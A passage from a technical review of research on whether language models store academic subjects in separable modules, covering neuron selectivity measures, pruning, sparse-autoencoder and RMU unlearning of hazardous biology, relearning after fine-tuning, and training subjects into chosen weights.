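A neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 in every domain. The researchers counted a neuron as selective if its highest share was above 0.60, meaning it was more than 1.5 times as active in one domain as in the other three combined. No neuron reached this level, and the cutoff for the top 1% was a share of at most 0.39.

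Armstrong and colleagues repeated the test with English, Spanish, Chinese and program code as the four domains. This time, 0.65% to 1.14% of each model's neurons were selective. They conclude that separate groups form only where the training data differ at the level of tokens. Questions about biology and physics share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so training on them changes many of the same weights.

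However, the measure favours domains whose text differs from the others on every token. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 0.1 on ordinary words and 2.1 on biological terms. If these terms make up 5% of the tokens in the biomedical questions and appear nowhere else, the neuron's average activity is 0.2 for biomedical questions and 0.1 for each of the other three domains. Its biomedical share is therefore 0.2/0.5, or 0.40. That would put it in the top 1% of neurons but far below the threshold, although it responds only weakly to anything except biology. A neuron for Chinese characters passes the threshold easily because it can be active throughout a Chinese text.

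The domains also overlap, because elementary science includes some biology. A neuron that is equally active on biomedical and elementary science questions, and inactive on everything else, has a share of only 0.5. The result therefore rules out neurons that are active almost exclusively on one of these domains, but not neurons or groups that respond strongly to a subject's characteristic words.

Armstrong and colleagues also took the 2% of neurons with the highest share in each domain and measured the overlap between each pair of sets, dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. The overlap was 1.2% to 1.6% for biomedical and elementary science questions, about 1.0% for two random sets of this size, and below 0.2% for every other pair of domains. The biomedical and elementary science questions come from different tests, so shared subject matter is a plausible reason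 for their small extra overlap.

A simple classifier could identify the domain from the models' internal activity with an accuracy above 85%, so the models do represent the subject in some form. This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because always answering "elementary science" would be right for over 40% of the questions. The elementary science questions all come from their own tests, which may have a recognisable style. A subject can also be easy to identify from a model's activity as a whole even if no neuron specialises in it, because small differences across many neurons can together reveal it.

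Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, measured how the activity of each pair of entries in a layer's output correlates as the model reads a text, and used the correlations as links in a graph. In Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, nearly 40 of the 50 most connected entries were the same for every text they examined. This suggests that texts on different subjects share a large core of highly connected entries.

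Zheng and colleagues also found an entry that was consistently active for science and engineering subjects but almost inactive for the social sciences. One example out of hundreds of entries is weak evidence of a general pattern, and the entry may be responding to numbers and formulas, which are more common in scientific questions, rather than to the subject. They have not yet tested whether their graphs divide into communities, so it isn't known whether any community would match a subject.

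Existing models and data allow a better test. A researcher could take exam questions, encyclopedia articles and informal discussions about biology, physics and law, in equal numbers for each combination. They could then group components by their activity or effects on this text, and label each group by the subject or format that best predicts its activity on new text. Masking the technical terms would show how much the groups' activity depends on vocabulary. A group that still responded to biology in all three formats, and much more than to physics, would be the first good candidate for a group that matches a subject.

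## Whether one subject can be removed without harming others

A group of components may respond to biology in every format, but it is separable only if a developer can remove it without damaging the model's other knowledge. The groups for single countries in Gemma-2-2b passed a small version of this test. Researchers have also tried to remove whole domains from trained models by pruning neurons, changing SAE features and fine-tuning. Others have trained models to keep a subject in chosen weights, which works much better.

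### Measuring selectivity

Selectivity compares the damage that an intervention does to the target domain with the damage it does elsewhere. Removing any large set of components harms a model somewhat, so both figures should be net of the damage from removing a random set of the same size:

selectivity = (net damage to the target) / (average net damage to other domains)

A value near 1 means that the intervention harms everything about equally. Suppose a researcher finds 500 neurons that are most active on biology texts and labels them "biology". The table gives invented figures for the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, when the researcher removes different sets of neurons.

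| Neurons removed (invented data) | Biology | Chemistry | Law | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 "biology" neurons | 24 | 22 | 19 | 22 |
| 500 neurons from another cluster | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 500 random neurons | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Removing the "biology" cluster harms other subjects almost as much as biology. The net damage is 21 points for biology and 18 for the other subjects, so its selectivity, the ratio of the two, is only about 1.2, even though removing the cluster damages biology eight times as much as removing random neurons does. Removing the other cluster does less net damage to biology, at 9 points, but only 1 point to the other subjects, so its selectivity is 9.

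The ratio of damage in the target subject to damage elsewhere becomes unreliable when the damage elsewhere is close to zero, so reporting both figures is best. The result also depends on which other subjects are tested. A cluster for all of natural science would look like a biology cluster if the only subjects tested were biology, law and history.

### Early attempts with code and biology

In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) tried to remove programming ability from several families of open models. They scored each neuron by dividing its average activity on source code by its average activity on general text, removed the 2% of feedforward neurons with the highest scores, and repeated both steps. In Meta's 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, when accuracy on code had fallen by 35%, accuracy on general text had fallen by about 5%. When accuracy on code had fallen by 80%,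 accuracy on general text had fallen by about 20%, so the removal became less selective as they removed more neurons. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text.

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge of biology from two Gemma models with about two billion parameters each. They used WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the answer choices. This left 172 questions for the older model.

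When Farrell and colleagues switched off a single feature for evolution and natural selection, the model still gave the right answer to a question about bats a probability above 99%. When they instead set the feature to about −20 wherever it fired, the model became just as sure of a wrong answer. A large negative value adds a strong vector to the residual stream, so the method may simply disrupt the model whenever it processes biology text. To test this, they made the biology features trigger randomly chosen directions instead of their own. The random directions worked just as well in the older model but much worse in the newer one.

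In the newer model, changing 10 to 20 features removed a substantial part of the tested knowledge, but it hurt performance on unrelated questions more than Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) did. RMU is a fine-tuning method that pushes the model's activations on target text in a random direction while preserving them on other text. The unrelated questions covered US history, geography, computer science and human aging, so the test did not measure how much ordinary biology the model lost. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) later combined the two approaches by using SAE features to choose the direction in which fine-tuning pushes the activations.

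### Languages, academic subjects and kinds of reasoning

Armstrong and colleagues, who found no neurons devoted to one academic subject, also tested what happens when neurons are removed. For each domain, they switched off the 2% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated there, then subtracted the effect of switching off the same number of random neurons. When the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and program code, the loss on the target domain rose by an average of 1.82 nats in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.19 in Llama-3.2-3B and 3.37 in Mistral-7B. A rise of 1 nat means that the probability of the correct token typically falls by a factor of about 2.7. The average loss on the other domains changed by at most 0.06 nats.

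The four domains in these figures appear almost perfectly separable, but they did not include mathematics. Switching off the code neurons also reduced accuracy on mathematical word problems in English by 16 to 24 points more than switching off random neurons did. The test used only 150 problems, but the effect was large in all three models. Code is therefore separable from Spanish and Chinese but not from mathematics, which is consistent with the SAE lobe that covered both code and mathematics.

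Academic subjects were much harder to separate. Switching off a subject's neurons reduced accuracy by an average of 12 to 18 points on that subject and 3 to 8 points on the others, with a selectivity of at most 2.4. Armstrong and colleagues describe this pattern as flat, though it is slightly selective. Switching off the neurons for elementary science lowered accuracy on every subject.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found higher selectivity in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, though they studied kinds of reasoning rather than subjects. They used 46 tasks in four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain. For each task, they wrote pairs of slightly different problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated which neurons mattered most for the difference and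 selected the top 0.1%. Then they gave the model problems from another task and replaced these neurons' activity on each problem with their activity on its altered version.

| Domain of the neurons | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in the domain | Loss of accuracy in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
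| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Across all pairs of tasks, the average loss was 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% between domains. The within-domain figure is higher than three of the four results it averages, so formal reasoning must account for roughly half of the pairs or more. Some tasks in the same domain are also very similar, such as arithmetic problems in different formats, which makes damage within the domain more likely. Still, the neurons for social and physical reasoning did about four times as much damage within their own domain as outside it.

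The two studies covered different domains and also chose neurons differently. Han and colleagues chose them by their estimated effect on the answer, while Armstrong and colleagues chose them by activity, which is often a poor guide to importance. Applying Han and colleagues' method to biology, law and history would show whether subjects are really less separable than kinds of reasoning.

### Pruning a model down to one skill

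Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried to keep only one skill, writing Python, instead of removing one. In Llama-3.2-1B, they estimated how much removing each neuron would change the loss on Python files, then removed the neurons with the smallest estimated effect. The loss rose quickly, but some further training on Python restored performance. After a moderate amount of this training, models with randomly chosen neurons removed did just as well. They conclude that the relevant features do not seem to be confined to a set of "Python" neurons, or at least not to one that their estimates can identify.

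This can be consistent with the strong effect of the code neurons, because Armstrong and colleagues did no retraining. A model may depend on particular neurons for code and still be able to relearn the skill using other neurons. The Python experiment also does not measure selectivity, because the researchers did not test what the pruned models could do outside Python.

Michaud and colleagues measured both the skill they kept and the one they wanted to remove in small artificial networks. Each network had to decide whether the number of ones in certain positions of an input was odd or even, and extra "control" bits showed which positions to count. The networks learned two independent groups of these tasks. The researchers then pruned as many neurons as they could while keeping one task from the first group. Often the network could still partly do a task from the second group, so the two skills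 shared neurons. In other networks, the same procedure removed the unwanted skill completely. The networks differed only in their random seed, so the same data and design can produce skills that separate easily or hardly at all.

Further training could also create the separation. The researchers trained the network on the wanted task with an added penalty,

R = Σ √(sum of the squared weights of one neuron)

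where the outer sum runs over all neurons. A penalty on the squared weights themselves pushes less and less as the weights approach zero. This one keeps pushing until all of a neuron's weights are zero, so the network gradually concentrates the wanted skill in fewer neurons and loses the rest. After this training, the researchers could no longer recover the unwanted skill.

Other experiments show why some skills may be inseparable in principle. One task combined four simpler ones, so the network had to count 16 positions instead of four. When the training data included the simpler tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined task, but none did without them. If subjects similarly build on shared basic skills, removing one of those skills would harm every subject that depends on it.

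### Shared parts, backups and relearning

Shared components are the most obvious obstacle to removing a domain. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked neurons in six mixture-of-experts models by the size of their contributions on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code text. They made nine lists, with separate ones for multiple-choice questions and longer answers in every domain except code. Among the top 6.25% of neurons on each list, two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74%, and different kinds shared 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

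The important neurons depend on the domain, but on average only 28% to 40% of the neurons on a list were unique to that list. They also depend on the format. Lists for the same domain in different formats shared 35% of their neurons, averaged over four list lengths, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples in the same format. A developer who identified medical neurons from exam questions could miss many that matter when the model writes about medicine.

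Redundancy, as in the six neurons for "an", also makes removal harder. Backup components can take over when others are removed, which is partly why Pochinkov and Schoots recalculated their scores after every step.

Removed knowledge can also return after brief retraining. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used RMU to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned it on a mixture that was half biology, and within 50 steps its loss on biology was back to that of an ordinary model. A model that had never seen the biology articles needed 325 steps to reach the same loss, which suggests that RMU had left most of the knowledge in place.

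Fine-tuning can restore a removed subject even when it doesn't focus on that subject. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) used RMU on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and reduced its accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 83.2% to 44.1%. After 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning, accuracy returned to 78.3%. A removal test without retraining can therefore make a subject look more separable than it is.

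### Why a failed removal does not rule out a module

The units may be wrong. Suppose a model computes two unrelated quantities, x for biology and y for law, and stores them in two neurons as

n₁ = (x + y)/√2 and n₂ = (x − y)/√2

Switching off either neuron damages both subjects equally, so the selectivity is 1. No set of neurons separates the two subjects, but removing the direction (n₁ + n₂)/√2, which equals x, removes biology without affecting law.

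The selection method can also fail. Michaud and colleagues scored neurons one at a time, which can miss groups of neurons that compensate for one another, and they note that a more sophisticated method might succeed. The domains may also be too broad. The biomedical category of Armstrong and colleagues combined anatomy, biology, chemistry and clinical knowledge, so anatomy and chemistry could have separate modules even if the whole category does not form one. A failed removal is evidence that the chosen components are not a separable module, but it becomes evidence that no such module exists only as more methods fail.

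### Training a subject into chosen weights

A developer can decide in advance where a model will learn a subject, instead of searching for a module afterward. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) limited which weights certain examples could change, then deleted those weights after training. In a 700-million-parameter model, they directed the updates for 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers.

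Deleting the neurons at first damaged the model on both kinds of text, raising the loss by 1.69 on virology text and 1.94 on ordinary web text. Cloud and colleagues then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text and tried to restore its performance on virology with two examples. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before on virology text but only 0.03 higher on web text. The effect on virology was almost as large when they excluded the 20 tokens, so the chosen neurons had also learned related material. They call this absorption. Once the chosen neurons help predict virology words, they also become active on related text and reduce the errors there, which leaves less for other weights to learn.

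Shilov and colleagues developed the method further in their Wikipedia model. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. Biology articles could change only these components, and the researchers trained the model on some of the other articles with these components switched off. Deleting the components raised the loss on biology above that of a model trained without the biology articles. General knowledge suffered about as much as it would from 5% less training. Medicine, chemistry and environmental science suffered more than they did when the researchers only left out the biology articles. The removal was hard to reverse, since the model needed 350 steps of retraining to recover its biology, as many as a model trained without articles on any of these four subjects.

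Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to several domains at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They added small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp beside the main feedforward part of each layer. Switching off any combination of modules removes the corresponding domains, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. In an 800-million-parameter model, the results were close to those of separate models trained without the relevant data. For the version that kept only virology, the results stayed close to those of its separately trained equivalent at sizes up to 5 billion parameters.

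The researchers express a model's loss on a domain as the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. When they labelled only half the training data, the average for removed domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 when they left out the labelled examples. Absorption probably explains the advantage, since unlabelled virology text still mostly trained the virology module. The 0.60 average is still far from zero because a model can learn from ordinary text much of what it needs to predict specialised text. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with useful ones.

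These methods require training a model from scratch, but Jin and colleagues moved hazardous knowledge into removable parts of existing models. They added copies of the experts that a mixture-of-experts model used more often on hazardous biology than on general text. During further training, text on hazardous biology could change only the new experts, and the model processed general text without them. They also trained the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them.

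In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio by 48.4 points and changed accuracy on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, by less than 3 points. After a light round of RMU to remove what remained, accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 32.4%, compared with about 25% for guessing. The same 250 million tokens of fine-tuning raised it only to 42.8%. But the MMLU average could hide damage to neighbouring subjects. If accuracy fell by 25 points in six subjects and stayed the same in the other 51, the average would fall by only 2.6 points.

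These results show that a transformer can keep a subject in separate weights with little loss of general ability. They don't show that ordinary training produces this separation, because the researchers chose the weights and controlled which examples could change them. In an experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues chose four topics by alphabetical order and could isolate even "A Deadline or Time Limit", which is unlikely to be a natural module. Ordinary training rewards accurate predictions wherever the model stores its knowledge, so it creates no comparable pressure to keep subjects apart.

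The mixture-of-experts models provide some direct evidence that the separation did not exist beforehand. Jin and colleagues weakened the original experts they had copied instead of switching them off, because switching them off would have severely damaged the model's general abilities. The experts most closely associated with hazardous biology evidently contributed a great deal to other abilities too.
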